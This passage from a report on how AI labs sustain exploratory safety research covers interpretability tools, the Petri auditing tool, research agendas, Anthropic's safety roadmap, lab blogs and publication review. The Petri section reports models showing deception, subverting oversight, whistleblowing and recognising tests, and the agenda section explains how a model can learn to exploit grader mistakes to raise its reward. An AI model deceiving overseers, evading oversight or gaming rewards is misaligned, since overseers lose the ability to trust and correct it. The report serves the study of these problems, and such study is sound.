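Other researchers have extended the method itself. Anthropic's original graphs focused on the computation that transcoders imitate. The research group OpenMOSS added attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information from one word to another. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences, applied a technique from systems biology for finding recurring patterns in networks. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations wrote a joint review of circuit tracing in August 2025.

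This is probably the best example of research that launches can't interrupt, since people outside Anthropic can use, repair and extend the tool. The work still depends on a few people. Chanin develops SAELens, Hanna develops the circuit-tracing library, and Neuronpedia hosts the demonstrations for Google's and Anthropic's releases. An Anthropic launch manager can't reassign them, but they could take other jobs or run out of funding.

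### Petri, from Anthropic to Meridian Labs

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests a model's behaviour rather than its internal workings. A user writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An "auditor" model then simulates the users and tools in a conversation with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Petri*, a researcher can test a hypothesis about a model with minutes of hands-on work.

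In the first study using Petri, researchers used 111 instructions to test 14 frontier models. Anthropic reported finding deception, attempts to subvert oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with human misuse. The study shows that Petri can provoke a wide range of bad behaviour, but simulated situations can't show how often that behaviour happens with real users.

Petri also began in the fellows program, but it soon became part of release work, and Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. This gave the company a reason to maintain it that was unrelated to protecting exploratory research. The UK AI Security Institute also made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

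In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds tools for evaluating AI (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any lab, so that people would trust its results. It also means that Anthropic can't reassign Petri's developers to a Claude launch. Anthropic didn't mention who would pay them, and it is too early to tell whether Meridian can keep up with new models.

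Petri needs less adapting to new models than Gemma Scope does, because it only has to exchange messages with them. But its tests can become less reliable as models get better at recognising that they are being tested. The third version, released with the handover, has an add-on called Dish that makes the simulation more realistic by using the model's real instructions and surrounding software. A lab has these for its own products but outsiders may not, so the lab may be able to run a more convincing version of the same test.

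### OpenAI's Transformer Debugger

OpenAI's Superalignment team released Transformer Debugger, a tool for studying small language models, in March 2024, two months before the company closed the team. According to the announcement, users could investigate why a model chose one word over another, see which components contributed, and change them without first writing code. The release included software for running GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had introduced five years earlier (InfoQ, 2024).

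The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the code's last change to 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the team's closure became public. Its spring 2025 record shows that 4,075 users had bookmarked the project and 244 had copied it, so there was plenty of interest. OpenAI hadn't formally retired the project, and the open licence let anyone continue it. But in April 2026, the SourcePulse page *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg* still listed the project's last update as at least a year old. TransformerLens, a community-run library for similar research, had been updated the day before.

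The timing suggests that the closure ended maintenance, but doesn't prove it. Research software often stops being updated after a few months, and a tool for GPT-2 would have needed a lot of work to stay useful. Someone may also have continued one of the 244 copies under another name. OpenAI kept releasing interpretability work, and later worked with Neuronpedia to publish a small model with unusually few connections, which makes its circuits easier to read. Both OpenAI's tool and Anthropic's circuit-tracing tool had open code and public interest, but only Anthropic's had a continuing maintainer and support from an outside organization.

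### Limits of open releases

Open models trail the strongest closed ones, so outsiders often can't study a dangerous ability when it first appears. Gemma Scope 2 covers models of up to 27 billion parameters. Google says some behaviours emerge only at the larger scales within that range, and outsiders can't use Gemma Scope 2 to study any that emerge only in models above it. Petri can test closed models, but its users see only what those models write and do. They can't check whether a model recognised the test without saying so, a check Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

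Labs also keep internal data, such as Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts, to themselves. Outsiders can't use Anthropic's library to repeat its studies of Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's parameters.

Companies can change what they publish with each new model. Google released autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but Neuronpedia credits the set it hosts for Gemma 4 to Chanin. Google may still produce its own. If it doesn't, outsiders can keep making them, as Chanin has, as long as Google keeps releasing the models.

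## Published agendas and research blogs

A project may consist of a question and some rough results before it produces a tool that the lab can release. At that stage, the lab can list the question in a published agenda, and its researchers can post the rough results on a blog.

A published agenda makes it harder for a lab to drop a question quietly, because readers can ask what happened. It also attracts researchers who want to work on the question, at the lab or elsewhere. A blog makes publishing quicker, so when a launch interrupts a project, the team can leave a record for others to use, although the blog doesn't keep the project going. In the earlier example, a lab's launches left a team seven clear weeks at a time. If a paper needs eight weeks of writing and checking (an invented figure), the team can't finish it in one stretch, but it can post a note that takes three days.

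Outsiders can hold a lab to an agenda only if it is specific enough to check. OpenAI's four-year deadline for Superalignment didn't prevent the company from closing the team early, but it let outsiders see that the closure was early. Ideally an agenda would state who is responsible for each question, when they expect an answer, and what staff and compute they have.

### Two agendas from 2025

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, posted in January 2025, describes problems that members of its Alignment Science team thought important, which the company sorted into categories. It names no owners, dates or resources. Anthropic said that this was not a list of what the team was working on, coordinating or supporting, and that the company lacked the capacity to invest in many of the directions. The document therefore does not commit Anthropic to pursuing any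 of them.

The list is better suited to recruiting, because some entries give outsiders enough detail to start work. One entry is about training a model on a flawed reward. Let R be the reward that human graders give an answer, and R* the reward they would give if they never made mistakes. If the mistakes are random, a model gains little from trying to exploit them. But if graders always accept wrong answers that cite official-looking sources, a capable model can learn to predict the difference between R and R*, and add such sources to raise its score. Anthropic suggested building test cases from a known R*, then looking for ways to use the model itself to make R more accurate.

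The team's blog later covered several subjects on the list, including whether models' written reasoning is honest (April 2025), monitors that read a model's internal activity (June), and removing dangerous knowledge (December). This is weak evidence that the agenda kept the work going, because the team had written the list from its own interests. Another entry proposed automatically detecting when a strong model understands something that a weaker one doesn't, an idea Anthropic believed nobody had explored. By July 2026 no title on the blog mentioned this idea, though Anthropic had never said it would do the work.

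In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists as the lab's public alignment agenda. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan (2025) interviewed one of the lab's research scientists about the agenda. They discussed its assumptions: current methods will continue to drive progress, AI won't stop at human ability, nobody knows how soon it will get there, and its abilities will grow fairly continuously, though perhaps at an accelerating rate. They then discussed defences against misuse and misalignment.

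The interview did not cover owners, deadlines or budgets, so the paper appears to be a strategy rather than a work plan. The review also lists Google DeepMind's safety teams, including those for amplified oversight, interpretability and loss of control, so outsiders can guess which team might do which work. But the lab's recruiting post listed six goals for the end of 2025, which were much easier to check.

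In an interview excerpted in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah said his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, depending on the work, and doesn't try to forecast every problem that AI might cause. This is a reason to avoid distant deadlines, because it makes it hard to say when a problem will be solved. A lab could still say how many people are working on it.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

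Anthropic began publishing dated goals in 2026. On 24 February, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, and committed to maintaining a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that safety work can require sacrifices from several departments and be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Anthropic hoped that public goals would help such work compete with those priorities.

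As of May 2026, Anthropic had seven goals on the roadmap. The table shows what Anthropic had reported about each by 19 October.

| Goal in May 2026 | Target date | Outcome by 19 October |
|---|---|---|
| "Moonshot" security research | 15 May, then 30 September 2026 | Broadly achieved, by Anthropic's account |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic considered it met on 8 July |
| Keeping Claude's training in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
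| Better internal testing of safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Monitoring all important internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Many smaller security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with two areas added |

The moonshots were the most exploratory of these goals. In one project, Anthropic studied whether it could develop AI on isolated networks under extreme security. In the other, it looked for ways to prove that a model's output came from a particular set of parameters and that nobody had tampered with it.

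On 5 May, ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic postponed the deadline by 138 days. It said it had moved the resources to the smaller security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety in the next few months. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. This is a documented case of the conflict March described. Anthropic didn't mention a launch, and its reasons may have been good. But without a published date, it would have had little reason to tell outsiders about the delay.

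The research continued, and by October Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was running real workloads to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had neglected the matching physical security "in favor of other work". The second project had also produced a working prototype, and the new checks on internal traffic had caught one rare, harmless fault.

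For its alignment goal, Anthropic had promised to check its training data systematically against Claude's constitution, the public document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave. It had also promised regular alignment assessments that used interpretability and tests on deliberately misaligned models. In October it reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, but that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than planned. It no longer routinely ran the training-data check, which had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Dropping an unproductive check seems sensible, and Anthropic explained it openly.

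Anthropic replaced the roadmap's whole alignment goal with only a promise to keep its public constitution up to date while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. The roadmap has therefore had no dated goal for alignment research since 19 October. Even the retired goal was mostly about checking models and reporting the results in launch documents, so it would have done little for researchers studying systems that don't exist yet.

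A missed goal has few formal consequences. The policy calls the goals "not hard commitments", and missing one doesn't stop Anthropic from training or launching a model. The company must discuss missed goals and changes to the roadmap in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve these reports and send them to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions.

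Colleagues may put more pressure on managers than any of this, because all full-time employees can read the roadmap without the public version's redactions and ask why a project has stopped. The Responsible Scaling Officer must also monitor whether the policy has enough resources. That makes someone formally responsible for the whole roadmap, but the public version doesn't name who leads each goal or give a budget.

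### Blogs for unfinished research

OpenAI opened its alignment research blog in December 2025. OpenAI's *Hello World* calls the blog "a lab notebook" for ideas that are too early, narrow or fast-moving for a full paper, including some that the company would not otherwise have published.

A member of the Alignment team who announced the blog said that, on joining OpenAI that January, they had found more safety research than expected, but much of it had no suitable place to be published. It was often too short or informal for the company's main blog, and most OpenAI researchers didn't use LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post. This is some evidence that unpublished safety research was continuing at OpenAI after Superalignment closed, although it comes from an employee promoting a new blog.

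The blog drew useful criticism almost at once. OpenAI had introduced its research as helping to develop AI that can improve itself, and a reader objected that a safety team should first ask whether anyone can build such a system safely. OpenAI responded by adding an earlier statement that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems that they cannot control.

In November 2026, OpenAI featured two posts on the blog. One described a more efficient way to choose data for testing a model's safety. The other was an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Neither is a clear example of exploratory research, since better testing would help with launches and the essay is not a research note, but two featured posts may not be typical of the blog.

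Anthropic's Alignment Science team modelled its blog on the informal updates that the interpretability team posts on its Transformer Circuits site. The blog carries early findings that don't seem to warrant a full publication, along with summaries of finished papers.

Google DeepMind's researchers mostly post informal work to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In one progress update, Smith and seven colleagues shared research snippets that they didn't think suited a paper. When OpenAI opened its blog, a Google DeepMind researcher argued that a separate company site mainly improves the company's reputation and doesn't help readers much. That seems right for people who already use the forums, but the OpenAI researcher's account suggests that some employees will publish more if they don't have to join an unfamiliar community first.

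### Counting posts on Anthropic's blog

Anthropic dates its posts by month, so it is possible to look for gaps around launches.

| Quarter | Posts |
|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 7 |
| January to March 2025 | 10 |
| April to June 2025 | 8 |
| July to September 2025 | 5 |
| October to December 2025 | 14 |
| January to March 2026 | 9 |
| April to June 2026 | 8 |

The team posted in every month of this period except May and September 2025. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The team published six posts in October, including one on the release of Petri. Launch work may have delayed some of these posts.

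Other launches don't fit the pattern. The team published five posts in February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It published two posts in January 2026 and two more in February, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6. Two months without posts could also coincide with launches by chance. If a company launches models in half of all months, two months picked at random will both contain a launch about a quarter of the time.

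The count also includes recruiting announcements and work by external fellows. It leaves out projects the team abandoned without writing anything, and those matter most here. The number of posts can also stay steady while their subject changes. At least four of the nine posts in early 2026 were about auditing models, which is useful for launches. But auditing research can be exploratory too, so this doesn't show that the team had less freedom.

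### Publication review

A quick way to publish helps less if researchers have to wait for permission. Labs review papers before release, partly to avoid revealing dangerous information or commercial secrets. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its review stricter. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former scientists at the lab told the newspaper that the changes were meant to protect DeepMind's competitive advantage.

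Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind had begun requiring several approvals to publish research and holding certain papers for six months. Three former scientists said the lab was reluctant to publish work that could help competitors or make Gemini look weak beside rival models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the lab held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. These articles relay the same newspaper report, so they don't corroborate one another. Google DeepMind defended the changes, saying it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

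A six-month wait before publication especially hurts research on a current model. A lab that launches four models a year would release two newer ones before the paper came out, and readers might reasonably ask whether the problem still existed. The reported reluctance to show Gemini's weaknesses would also affect safety researchers more than most, because much of their job is finding weaknesses in models.

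The best first-hand evidence comes from Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI systems fail. In March, before the newspaper's report, he explained in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) why he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing ahead regardless of the rules. He blamed the lab's leaders and praised his immediate managers, but kept the details of his complaints private.

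Carlini moved to Anthropic after people at every level there told him that they treated safety as research to publish rather than as a competitive advantage. He gave this account before he started working there, and he admitted that he had received assurances others might not get.

Google DeepMind is not known to have exempted safety papers from the stricter review, and Carlini's experience suggests that security research, at least, wasn't exempt in practice. The lab still published its long paper on AGI safety in the same month as the newspaper's report, and its safety researchers have continued to publish since, so the review evidently didn't block safety research in general. But it may have delayed or softened papers about flaws in Gemini, and outsiders can't know how many papers the lab never published.

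It is also unclear how much review an informal post needs at any of the three labs. If a note that takes three days to write has to wait a month for approval, it loses most of its advantage over a paper, and the researcher may never post it if the lab has assigned them to a launch in the meantime.
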